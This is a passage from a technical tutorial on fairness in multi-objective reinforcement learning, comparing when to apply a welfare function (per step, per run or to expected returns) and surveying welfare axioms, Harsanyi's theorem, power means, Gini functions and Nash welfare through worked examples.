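- *welfare of expected returns*, which averages the totals and then applies W, $W(\mathbb E_\pi[\mathbf G])=W(\mathbf V^\pi)$.

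Researchers abbreviate the three options as RSR (returns of scalarised rewards), ESR (expected scalarised returns) and SER (scalarised expected returns). Hayes and colleagues report that most research on vector rewards uses the welfare of expected returns (SER), while game theorists mostly use expected welfare (ESR).

If W is a weighted sum, $W(\mathbf v)=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v$, all three are equal:

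$$\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf R_t\Bigr]=\mathbb E_\pi[\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf G]=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbb E_\pi[\mathbf G]$$

The first equality moves **w** outside the sum over steps, and the second moves it outside the expectation. Neither move is valid in general when W is nonlinear.

With the geometric mean as W, the taxi's policies score as follows:

| Policy | Per-step welfare | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
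|---|---|---|---|
| Always (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (1, 1) | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | **1.22** |

Per-step welfare cannot distinguish between policies here. No single step serves both districts, so every reward contains a zero and every policy scores 0. Under expected welfare, the total (1, 1) scores 1 and all others score 0. A policy's score is therefore its probability of producing (1, 1), and the best policy always produces it. Under the welfare of expected returns, choosing (3, 0) with probability p and (0, 2) otherwise gives the value vector (3p, 2 − 2p), whose geometric mean is √(6p(1 − p)). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals √1.5, about 1.22. However, every run of that policy leaves one district without a ride and so has a geometric mean of 0.

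The geometric mean and the minimum are both *concave*, which means that W of an average is never lower than the average of W:

$$W(\lambda\mathbf a+(1-\lambda)\mathbf b)\;\ge\;\lambda W(\mathbf a)+(1-\lambda)W(\mathbf b)\qquad\text{for } 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

Jensen's inequality extends this from two outcomes to any probability distribution, so for every policy

$$\mathbb E_\pi[W(\mathbf G)]\;\le\;W(\mathbb E_\pi[\mathbf G]).$$

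Fan and colleagues use this inequality to argue for expected welfare. If a policy has high expected welfare, its welfare of expected returns is at least as high, but the reverse doesn't hold. The two scores are equal for the plan (1, 1) because its total never varies. For the coin toss, expected welfare is 0 and the welfare of expected returns is 1.22.

Per-step welfare has no fixed place in this order. The geometric mean and the minimum both double when every entry doubles, so W(**a** + **b**) = 2W((**a** + **b**)/2), which is at least W(**a**) + W(**b**) because W is concave. Per-step welfare is therefore never higher than expected welfare for these two functions. But if W is the sum of square roots, which is also concave, three rides in A give a welfare of 3 when W is applied to each step and the results are added, and √3 when W is applied to the total.

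Hall and colleagues add a fourth possibility, which is to average each step over all runs, apply W to that average, and add up the steps. They compare all four with a task that somebody has to do twice. One person doing it alone bears a cost of 10, and two people sharing it bear 8 each. The designer wants to minimise the larger cost, so lower scores are better:

| Policy | Per-step welfare | Welfare of each step's average | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
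|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share both times | **16** | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One person, then the other | 20 | 20 | **10** | **10** |
| Toss a coin each time | 20 | **10** | 15 | **10** |
| Toss a coin for who goes first | 20 | **10** | **10** | **10** |

A designer who uses per-step welfare will make the two people share the task both times, at a cost of 16 each, although taking turns would cost only 10 each. Only expected welfare distinguishes the two coin tosses. If the two people toss a coin each time, half the time the same person does the task twice.

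### Which situations suit each criterion

Per-step welfare makes sense when the effects of a step cannot be offset later. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps do not add up to one hard collision.

The standard case for expected welfare is a patient choosing a treatment that trades off cure against side effects. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) points out that each patient cares about their own result, not the average over all patients. If half the patients are cured with terrible side effects and the other half have neither, the average may look like a reasonable compromise, even though no patient received it.

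Ding and colleagues illustrate the welfare of expected returns with a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling. Driving may be fastest on average, even though an accident occasionally makes it much slower. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that edits many videos every day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay.

The policy must run many times, and its return must also accumulate across those runs. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes this second condition from Roijers and colleagues' survey. A hospital may use one treatment policy for ten thousand patients, but one patient's cure doesn't compensate another for side effects, so what matters is how many runs the same beneficiary goes through.

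The taxi shows how many that has to be. Suppose it tosses a fair coin each morning between (3, 0) and (0, 2), and each district cares about its average number of rides over some period. The expected geometric mean of the two averages is:

| Days in the period | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss every morning | 0 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| (1, 1) every day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

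The coin toss is worse for periods of up to four days and better for longer ones. After 100 days, its value has nearly reached 1.22, which is what it is under the welfare of expected returns from the start. The welfare of expected returns is therefore a good approximation if residents look back over a month, but it is badly wrong for someone who needs a ride today.

An operator who can plan across days doesn't need the coin. Providing three rides in A on one day and two in B on the next gives (3, 2) every two days. The geometric mean is still 1.22 per day, but there is no risk of a long unlucky streak. In effect, the operator has redefined a run as two days and maximised expected welfare. Lengthening the run is often better than relying on averages.

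When the objective is the welfare of expected returns, the best action in a state can also depend on risks the agent has already survived. Ding and colleagues study a spacecraft that must travel to planet B and back as fast as possible while succeeding at least 88% of the time. On each leg, a slow route always succeeds and a direct route succeeds 90% of the time. A third option, teleporting, is too risky to meet the target. If the craft flew out by the slow route, it can return directly, for an overall success rate of 90%. If it flew out directly, it has to return slowly, because a second direct flight would lower the overall rate to 81%. The craft is safely at planet B in both cases, but the earlier risk still matters because the target covers all runs, including those that failed on the way out.

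### Fair prospects and fair results

Economists call an assessment *ex ante* if it concerns people's prospects before chance events occur, and *ex post* if it concerns what people actually get. The welfare of expected returns is ex ante, while per-step welfare and expected welfare are ex post.

Hall and colleagues compared the criteria by simulating a bus operator who divides up to four spare buses between a city centre and a suburb each day. They measured each area's benefit by the waiting time saved and maximised the smaller benefit over seven days. When the operator applied the minimum to each day separately, the two areas gained about equally every day, but both gained less over the week than under the other criteria. Applying the minimum to expected totals made the expected benefits nearly equal but left a large gap in weeks when demand in the city was high every day. When the minimum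 was applied to the totals in each run, the operator tracked which area was behind and compensated it, which substantially reduced the gap in both ordinary and extreme weeks.

Researchers in reinforcement learning disagree about which kind of fairness to aim for. Fan and colleagues chose expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when it is fair only on average and unfair in every run. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues instead that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness when W is nonlinear and that designers must optimise the welfare of expected returns. Welfare economists have had much the same argument since the 1960s.

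### Harsanyi's theorem

It began with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it for lotteries over social outcomes, with three assumptions:

- each individual's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so that a utility function U_i represents them;
- society's preferences satisfy the same axioms;
- society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if someone prefers p to q and nobody prefers q, society prefers p.

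Then, for some positive weights a_i and a constant b, society ranks every lottery p by

$$U(p)=a_1U_1(p)+\dots+a_nU_n(p)+b.$$

The core of the proof is short. Because society is indifferent whenever everyone else is, its utility depends only on the individual utilities, so U(p) = F(U₁(p), …, U_n(p)) for some function F. Now mix two lotteries with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Under the expected-utility axioms, every individual's utility for the mixture is the weighted average of the utilities for the two lotteries, and so is society's. Therefore

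$$F(\lambda\mathbf u+(1-\lambda)\mathbf v)=\lambda F(\mathbf u)+(1-\lambda)F(\mathbf v),$$

and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. The other half of the unanimity condition allows the weights to be positive. Nothing in the assumptions makes them equal.

A policy is a lottery over runs. If each beneficiary wants the highest expected total of their own component, then U_i is the i-th entry of the value vector, and the only objectives that satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions are weighted sums of the vector's entries. Skalse and Abate had to prove their own version of this result because Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, while a decision process can have infinitely many possible runs. Its policies can also produce only some of the lotteries over those runs.

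*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) adds the caveat that everyone must use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show what can happen otherwise. Under a proposed project, either Ann gains 20 and Bob loses 10, or Bob gains 20 and Ann loses 10. Each thinks their own favourable outcome has a 60% probability, so each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Both support the project, but at least one of them is wrong about the odds. A designer who computes every component from one set of transition probabilities avoids this problem, unless the beneficiaries don't believe the model.

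Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that a utility function of this kind describes how someone ranks gambles and need not measure how well off they are. If it doesn't, a weighted sum of such functions isn't the total welfare that utilitarians want to maximise. Mongin and Pivato think this shows only that the utilitarian interpretation needs extra assumptions, which other economists have since supplied.

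### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against the assumption that society should follow the expected-utility axioms. Suppose one unit of some good can go to Ann or to Bob. One policy always gives it to Ann, and the other tosses a fair coin. The expected sum is 1 under both policies, so with equal weights Harsanyi's formula ranks them equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Mark Machina later gave the example of a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them.

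Harsanyi replied that social choices should meet the same standards of rationality as private ones. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since the example tests those standards. Harsanyi also replied that being born as Ann or as Bob is already a lottery. Without knowing which of them they would be, a person would have an even chance of the good under both policies, and so no reason to prefer the coin. Grant and colleagues responded in 2010 that a lottery over who one is and a lottery over what one gets need not follow the same axioms.

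Replacing the sum with the geometric mean doesn't meet Diamond's objection if the designer applies it to each run. One person gets 1 and the other gets 0 however the coin lands, so any W that treats people alike gives the coin toss the same score as always choosing Ann. Mongin and Pivato conclude that the example is a problem for egalitarians as well as for utilitarians. The geometric mean does distinguish the two policies if the designer applies it to expected returns, giving 0.5 for the coin toss and 0 for always choosing Ann.

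This is the best argument for the position of *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, because a designer who considers only expected welfare has no reason to rotate who loses. But the welfare of expected returns guarantees only fair prospects, and the results can still be unfair, as the taxi's coin toss shows.

### What a concave welfare function costs

A concave W that isn't a weighted sum generally violates independence when applied to expectations, as the minimum did in the previous section. With the geometric mean, for example, the taxi's plans (3, 0) and (0, 2) both score 0, but a coin toss between them scores 1.22.

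The violation causes trouble if the agent reconsiders its plan. Suppose the coin toss committed the taxi to three rides in A, and it has given the first. It can still finish with (3, 0) or (1, 1). Evaluated from this point, finishing with (3, 0) scores 0, while choosing (1, 1) with probability 3/4 and (3, 0) otherwise has the value vector (1.5, 0.75) and scores about 1.06. An agent that replans at each step will therefore abandon the policy that was best at the start. Machina's mother has the same problem. After the coin has picked one child, she still has one present and two children, and unless she remembers that the other child had a chance, she will want to toss again.

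Ranking policies by the welfare of their expected returns can even favour a policy whose actual return always has lower welfare. Mongin and Pivato give an example from Adler and Sanchirico. One policy always gives (3, 1), and the other gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. The expected returns are (3, 1) and (2, 2), with geometric means of 1.73 and 2, so the second policy ranks higher even though its actual return always has a geometric mean of 0.

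Expected welfare avoids these problems but can overrule everyone's wishes. Both districts expect more rides from the taxi's 40:60 gamble between (3, 0) and (0, 2), with its value vector of (1.2, 1.2), than from the plan (1, 1). Yet the gamble's expected geometric mean is 0 and the plan's is 1. The conflict doesn't depend on anyone getting nothing. In another example from Mongin and Pivato, W is the sum of square roots, and each policy has two equally likely results:

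| Policy | Possible results | Each person's average | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| More unequal | (9, 81) or (81, 9) | 45 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Less unequal | (25, 64) or (64, 25) | 44.5 | 5 + 8 = **13** |

These examples assume that residents care only about their average number of rides. If they dislike risk, the conflict may disappear. Suppose a district's utility is the square root of its number of rides. The taxi's gamble then has an expected utility of 0.4 × √3, about 0.69, for A and 0.6 × √2, about 0.85, for B. The plan (1, 1) gives each district a utility of 1, so both prefer it. The expected sum of square roots is then the objective given by Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights. Before choosing a concave W, a designer should therefore ask whether the concavity represents the beneficiaries' attitude to risk or a concern for equality between them, because only a concern for equality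 conflicts with Harsanyi's assumptions.

The exact formula for W also matters more under expected welfare. The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank policies identically when applied to expected returns, but not always when applied to each run. For example, a certain (4, 4) has a lower expected geometric mean than an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9), at 4 against 5, but a higher expected sum of logarithms, at about 2.8 against 2.2. If both people care about their average return, they prefer the gamble, but maximizing the expected sum of logarithms selects the certain outcome, even though neither option creates inequality between them.

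Marc Fleurbaey proposed a rule in 2010 that prevents this. It scores each run by the amount that would be just as good for society if everyone received it, and then averages these scores. For (1, 9) under the geometric mean, that amount is 3, since (3, 3) has the same geometric mean. The geometric mean and the minimum both equal this amount, so expected welfare with either of them follows Fleurbaey's rule. The rule respects unanimous preferences when there is no risk and when everyone always gets the same amount as each other, but Diamond's objection still applies to it.

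Other economists combine the two kinds of fairness. The simplest way is a weighted average, with weight λ on the welfare of expected returns and 1 − λ on expected welfare. For the taxi and the geometric mean, (1, 1) is still the best plan when λ is at most 2/3. Fleurbaey objects that such averages can inherit both defects, because they can favour policies with worse results in every case and can overrule unanimous preferences. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler instead compute several weighted averages over people and chance events and score a policy by the lowest. In Mongin and Pivato's illustration, always favouring Ann scores 0.3, tossing a coin scores 0.4 and always sharing equally scores 0.5. This ranking satisfies both Diamond and those who want equal results. However, it is hard to say what the weights mean or how to choose them.

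Adler and Sanchirico favor judging results: "Policymakers should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects." They note that this view usually justifies spending more on pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, where everyone faces a small risk and a few people suffer very badly. For a system that affects identifiable people over a limited period, their position seems the safer default, because a person who ends up with nothing benefits little from having had a fair chance.

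### Harm on several timescales

Sometimes no single criterion is enough. Mertens and colleagues mention radiotherapy, where each session must spare the surrounding organs and the total dose must still kill the tumour. They also describe companies that want a low average waiting time but lose customers' goodwill if a few orders take a very long time.

Their main example is a small company whose three workers handle toxic substances. Every day for 30 days, the agent assigns each worker to one of three tasks. The dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus some random noise. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

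| | Task with toxicity 70 | Task with toxicity 25 | Task with toxicity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The welfare function uses an S-shaped curve. A worker counts for nearly 1 when the dose is well below a limit, exactly 0.5 at the limit and nearly 0 far above it, and W adds up the three workers. The limit is 25 for a single day and 400 for a month. Mertens and colleagues applied the daily curve to each step, and the monthly curve either to each run's total or to the expected total. They trained one algorithm for each criterion and a fourth on the product of all three scores, with three random seeds each:

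| Criterion | Algorithm | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step welfare | Deep Q-network | Workers mostly stay on the task that matches their skill |
| Expected welfare | Policy gradient that tracks past doses | Workers switch tasks, and all three finish the month near 400, sometimes exceeding the daily limit |
| Welfare of expected returns | Modified proximal policy optimisation | Workers 1 and 2 rotate and stay below 400, while worker 3 gets far more |
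| All three multiplied | Evolution strategy | Worker 3 does the most toxic task even more often |

A designer who looks only at single days can miss doses that exceed the limit over a month. If each worker keeps the task that matches their skill, the daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all well below 25. But over 30 days worker 1 accumulates 525, well above the monthly limit.

The differences between the learned policies are weaker evidence, because they may come from the algorithms instead of the criteria. Suppose worker 3 always does the most toxic task, worker 1 the middle one and worker 2 the mildest. Without noise, their monthly doses are 1,680, 187.5 and 120, and the monthly score is about 0 + 0.99 + 1.00 = 1.99. If all three finish at 400, the score is 1.5. Because the schedule is fixed, the monthly doses vary only with the daily noise, so its expected welfare should be close to its welfare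 of expected returns. This schedule should therefore beat the balanced policy under both criteria. The algorithm for expected welfare probably missed the best policy for its objective. With one algorithm per criterion and three seeds, the experiment cannot rule this out.

The sacrifice of worker 3 results from adding up S-shaped curves, not from combining timescales, because a worker who is already far above the limit loses almost nothing more from further exposure. Multiplying the three scores doesn't remove the incentive, since each score is a sum over workers and stays high even when worker 3 contributes nothing. Taking the minimum over workers would remove it, because the sacrifice would then score nearly 0 and the balanced schedule 0.5.

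Even then, no schedule could keep everyone's expected dose below the monthly limit. Each worker's dose is the toxicity of their task multiplied by one minus their skill, and the three toxicities always add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If all three workers received the same dose D, then D/0.25 + D/0.4 + D/0.8 would equal 3,150, so D would be about 406. Any schedule that gives one worker less gives another more, and noise only raises the average dose because negative doses count as zero. Mertens and colleagues call the experiment an illustrative proof of concept and conclude that the employer needs more workers or better protection.

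## Choosing the welfare function

After deciding when to combine the components, a designer must still choose the formula for W. Economists usually narrow the choice by stating *axioms*, conditions that a reasonable ranking should meet, and proving which functions meet them. The vectors below are value vectors, so W measures the welfare of expected returns, but most of the axioms are equally reasonable for the total rewards from a single run.

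### Five axioms

*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) states two versions of *monotonicity*, or the Pareto principle. Under weak Pareto, welfare rises if everyone gains, so (2, 2) beats (1, 1). Under strong Pareto, it also rises if one person gains and nobody loses, so (1, 2) beats (1, 1). The minimum meets only the weak version, because it gives (1, 2) and (1, 1) the same score.

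*Anonymity* requires that swapping people's names make no difference, so (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally good. Hall and colleagues treat this axiom as optional, because some beneficiaries may have a prior claim or represent more people. If district A has three times as many residents as district B, that is a good reason to rank (3, 1) above (1, 3).

*Continuity* requires that a ranking that holds for values approaching a limit also hold at the limit. The refined minimum from the first section, which compares the next-smallest entries when the smallest are equal, violates this. It ranks (1, 5) above (1, 2), but it ranks (0.999, 5) below (1, 2), and would do the same for any first entry below 1. A tiny error in estimating one person's value can therefore reverse a choice that matters a great deal to someone else. The plain minimum is continuous, but refining it in this way to satisfy strong Pareto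 loses continuity.

A continuous function can still be very sensitive to errors. The geometric mean of (1, 0) is 0 and that of (1, 0.01) is 0.1, so an error of 0.01 in one value changes the score by 0.1, ten times the error. Cousins and colleagues assume a fixed limit on how fast W can change. The minimum satisfies this assumption, but the geometric mean does not.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on how people fare under those two. Designers can violate it by dividing each component by its range over the available options, which lets anyone who can add a bad option influence the result. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two plans impose costs of (2, 4) and (4, 2) on two people, and a third plan costs (3, 3). Each person's costs span a range of 2, so the first two plans tie with a total rescaled cost of 3. If the third plan's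 costs change to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6. The first plan's total is then 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3 and the second's is 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3, so the first wins because its total is lower, although neither plan has changed.

The *Pigou–Dalton principle* concerns transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one that reduce the gap between them and leave the total unchanged, such as a move from (5, 1) to (4, 2). Fan and colleagues require such a transfer to raise welfare. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) requires only that it not lower welfare, a weaker condition that the sum also meets.

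The S-shaped curves that favoured sacrificing worker 3 in the previous section violate even the weaker form. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) questions whether a welfare function has to satisfy the principle, since a welfare function is not a measure of equality. Some apparent counterexamples come from measuring the wrong thing. If two patients each need ten pills to survive and only ten pills are available, both die under an equal split, but this is because pills are a poor measure of benefit. If the components measure survival instead, the equal split gives (0, 0) and giving all the pills to one patient gives (1, 0), so the principle no longer recommends the equal split.

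### When the individual outcomes are enough

Ranking outcomes by a function W of the individual values ignores everything else about them. The *welfarism theorem*, as Hall and colleagues present it, gives conditions under which a ranking must have this form. It concerns a rule that takes each person's evaluation of at least three outcomes and returns a complete and transitive ranking, whatever those evaluations are. If the rule meets weak Pareto, continuity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, there is a continuous function W such that

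$$x \text{ ranks at least as high as } y \iff W(u_1(x),\dots,u_n(x))\ge W(u_1(y),\dots,u_n(y)),$$

where u_i(x) is person i's evaluation of x. Hall and colleagues work with costs, so their inequality points the other way. The theorem doesn't need anonymity or Pigou–Dalton.

To sketch the proof, suppose everyone is indifferent between x and z. If x were slightly better for everyone, weak Pareto would rank it above z. As that improvement shrinks to zero, continuity implies that x is still at least as good as z. Exchanging x and z shows that z is also at least as good as x, so the two tie.

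Suppose that x gives (3, 1), y gives (2, 2), and the rule ranks x above y. If z also gives (3, 1), it ties with x and so ranks above y. By independence, z ranks above y whenever z gives (3, 1) and y gives (2, 2), even if x gives something else. The ranking therefore depends only on the numbers, not on which outcomes give them. The argument needs a third outcome, which is why there must be at least three.

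The theorem is more a guide than a proof for policies in a decision process, because it assumes that evaluations can take any values. The expected return of a coin toss between two policies must be the average of their expected returns. A designer can either assume that the ranking depends only on value vectors or derive this from a stronger axiom.

### Power means and Gini functions

Two families contain most of the welfare functions in use. For n people and a number p ≤ 1, the *power mean* is

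$$W_p(\mathbf v)=\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

At p = 1, the power mean is the average, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p approaches −∞ it becomes the minimum. When p is zero or negative, a single entry of 0 makes the score 0. If the components measure harm, the designer can instead minimise a power mean with p ≥ 1, as *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains.

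The *generalised Gini* function sorts the values from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(n)}$, and takes a weighted sum with the largest weight on the lowest value:

$$W_{\mathbf w}(\mathbf v)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,v_{(i)},\qquad w_1\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest value gives the minimum. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses weights that are all positive and strictly decreasing, which guarantees strong Pareto and the strict form of Pigou–Dalton.

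Both families meet anonymity, continuity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They differ on the other properties:

| Function | Strong Pareto | Equalising transfer | Ignores unaffected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | No effect | Yes |
| Power mean, p between 0 and 1 | Yes | Raises welfare | Yes |
| Power mean, p ≤ 0 (includes the geometric mean) | If all values are positive | Raises welfare if all values are positive | If all values are positive |
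| Minimum | No | Never lowers welfare | No |
| Gini, strictly decreasing positive weights | Yes | Raises welfare | No |

The last column shows a further axiom, which *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) lists as independence of unconcerned individuals. Suppose the Gini weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a change of policy moves two people from (4, 4) to (2, 9) while a third person's value stays the same. If the third person has 10, the score rises from 4.6 to 4.9. If the third person has 1, it falls from 2.2 to 2.1. The third person's value determines whether the change goes ahead, even though the change doesn't affect them, because it alters the other two people's ranks. Under the geometric mean, the change is an improvement whatever positive value the third person has, because 2 × 9 > 4 × 4.

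According to *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021), the Debreu–Gorman theorem shows that a welfare function that meets the standard axioms must rank outcomes in the same order as a sum of logarithms or powers of individual values. If the designer also requires that doubling everyone's value doubles the welfare score, the function must be a power mean.

The two families also give priority to the worst-off in different ways. Under a power mean, a small gain counts in proportion to $v_i^{\,p-1}$, so a gain to someone with half as much as another person counts $2^{1-p}$ times as much as the same gain to that other person. Under a Gini function, the priority depends only on rank. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a gain to the worse-off of two people counts three times as much, whether they have 1 and 1.01 or 1 and 100.

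### What each function chooses for the taxi

The taxi's undominated value vectors lie on the line from (3, 0) to (0, 2). Along this line, district B gains one ride for every 1.5 that A loses. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much priority W gives the worse-off district. The Pigou–Dalton principle doesn't determine the answer, because it covers only transfers that keep the total fixed.

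At the power mean's best point, a ride in B must count exactly 1.5 times as much as one in A, which means that

$$\left(\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)^{1-p}=1.5.$$

Combining this with the equation of the line, v₁/3 + v₂/2 = 1, gives:

| p | Weight on a gain to someone with half as much | Best value vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 1 | (3, 0) |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | (1.8, 0.8) |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 2 | (1.5, 1) |
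| −1 | 4 | (1.35, 1.10) |
| −∞ (minimum) | unlimited | (1.2, 1.2) |

The formula does not hold for the first row. The sum always counts the two rides equally, so the best point is at the end of the line. The vector (1.5, 1) comes from the fair coin toss in the previous section.

A Gini function, by contrast, gives weight w to the worse-off district and 1 − w to the other. As long as A has more rides, each ride B gains takes 1.5 from A and changes the score by w − 1.5(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above 0.6. Below 0.6 the best point is therefore (3, 0). Above 0.6 it is (1.2, 1.2), because beyond that point B becomes the better-off district and further moves lower the score. At exactly 0.6, every point between these two ties. An operator who wants a compromise such as (1.5, 1) therefore cannot reliably get it from a Gini function. A designer who raises w gradually from 0.5 will see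 no change until w passes 0.6, when the best point jumps to (1.2, 1.2).

With power means, the best plan can also change abruptly as p varies if the taxi is not allowed to randomise. The plan (1, 1) always scores 1, while (3, 0) scores 3 × 2^(−1/p) for positive p. The best plan is therefore (1, 1) at p = 0.6 and (3, 0) at p = 0.65.

### An argument for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only one welfare function satisfies all four of their axioms. A welfare function here scores each policy, given everyone's reward function. Three of the axioms are strong Pareto, anonymity and a form of continuity. The continuity axiom requires that if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two, formed by averaging their occupancy measures, ties with it.

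The fourth axiom is a stronger version of independence. It applies when switching from policy A to policy B in one problem multiplies each person's value by the same factor as switching from policy C to policy D in another, though the factor can differ between people. The measure must then rank C and D the same way as A and B. If every state has at least four actions, any measure that meets all four axioms ranks policies by the product of people's values, as the geometric mean does.

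The proof first turns the measure into a ranking of vectors. To compare **x** with **y**, it gives one action the reward **x** in every state and another the reward **y**, then compares the policies that always take them. By the fourth axiom, it doesn't matter which two actions are used. By continuity, each **x** is exactly as good as some vector (c, …, c) that gives everyone the same value, and F(**x**) is defined as c. Mandal and Gan show that comparisons of F don't change if each person's values are multiplied by a constant of their own. It follows from a result Osborne proved in 1976 that F must be an increasing function of $\prod_i v_i^{c_i}$, and anonymity makes the exponents equal. The construction needs four actions because it compares **x** and **y** with one vector that is better than both for everyone and another that is worse.

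For two people, a shorter argument shows why the product appears. Suppose that doubling the first person's value and halving the second's were an improvement. Then (2, 0.5) would beat (1, 1). Going from (0.5, 2) to (1, 1) also doubles the first value and halves the second, so (1, 1) would beat (0.5, 2). But (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) tie by anonymity, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that the change can't make things worse, so it must leave welfare the same. The argument works for any factor, not just 2, so all vectors with the same product tie, and by strong Pareto a larger product is better.

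The proof covers only positive values. With zeros, the product fails strong Pareto because it scores both (3, 0) and (2, 0) as 0. A Nash planner choosing between these two outcomes for the taxi would therefore not favor the one with the extra ride.

The minimum violates the fourth axiom as well as strong Pareto. In Mandal and Gan's example, with runs of eight steps, the first policy has the value vector (4, 4) and the second has (6, 3), so the first has the higher minimum. If the second person's rewards are four times as large, the vectors become (4, 16) and (6, 12), and the second policy has the higher minimum. This reversal violates the axiom because each person's ratio of values between the two policies has not changed. The second policy has the higher product both before and after the scaling.

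The same example rules out Gini functions unless the weight on the worse-off person is exactly 2/3, in which case both comparisons are ties. Mandal and Gan offer another example for that weight, but the ranking doesn't reverse with the numbers they print. Their conclusion is still correct, because with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, (3, 7) beats (4, 4), but (4, 0.4) beats (3, 0.7). The sum also fails the axiom, because it prefers (6, 3) to (4, 4) and (4, 16) to (6, 12).

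The sum, the minimum and Gini functions all satisfy ordinary independence of irrelevant alternatives, but this axiom also requires that only ratios matter, which rules them out. That requirement is reasonable if nobody knows how one person's units compare with another's, since multiplying someone's rewards by four may then be just a change of units. But if the values are years of healthy life, going from 4 to 16 makes the second person far better off, and someone who cares about the worst-off has a good reason to change their mind. The axiom also requires indifference between (10, 10) and (100, 1), which few people would accept if the units were comparable. So the theorem supports Nash welfare mainly where comparisons between people are unreliable. The next section discusses how to tell whether they are.

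### Other reasons to choose Nash welfare

Work on dividing indivisible goods singles out Nash welfare without assuming that only ratios matter. An allocation is *envy-free up to k goods* if, whenever one person prefers another's bundle, removing at most k items from that bundle ends the envy. In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) consider rules that maximise a welfare function that is continuous and strictly increasing for positive values. They prove that, for any fixed k, maximising Nash welfare is the only such rule that guarantees envy-freeness up to k goods. They assume that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values and that some allocation gives everyone something they value.

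Suppose two people share 40 identical items, each worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second. Maximizing the sum of their values gives everything to the second person. Maximizing the minimum gives 30 items to the first and 10 to the second, so that each has a value of 30, but the second person envies the first until 20 items are removed from the first person's bundle. With 400 items, 200 would have to be removed, so no fixed number k of removals is always enough. Maximizing the product gives each person 20 items. Envy-freeness also involves no comparison of values between people, because each person's envy depends only on how that person values the bundles. Someone who thinks the first person deserves more items because they get less value from each one will not accept envy-freeness as the test.

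Mandal and Gan's last argument is a guarantee for individuals. At the policy that maximises the product, moving slightly towards any other policy cannot raise the sum of the logarithms of the values. If V_i\* is person i's value under the Nash policy, this condition is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{V_i^{\pi}-V_i^*}{V_i^*}\le 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n\frac{V_i^\pi}{V_i^*}\le n,\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

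No term in the second sum is negative, so none can exceed n. Mandal and Gan conclude that everyone gets at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that maximises the minimum. Because the inequality holds for every policy, everyone also gets at least 1/n of the most they could get under any policy. In the taxi example, (1.5, 1) gives each district half of its maximum, which is 3 for A and 2 for B. The guarantee depends on randomising, because the deterministic plan with the largest product is (1, 1), which gives A only a third of its maximum.

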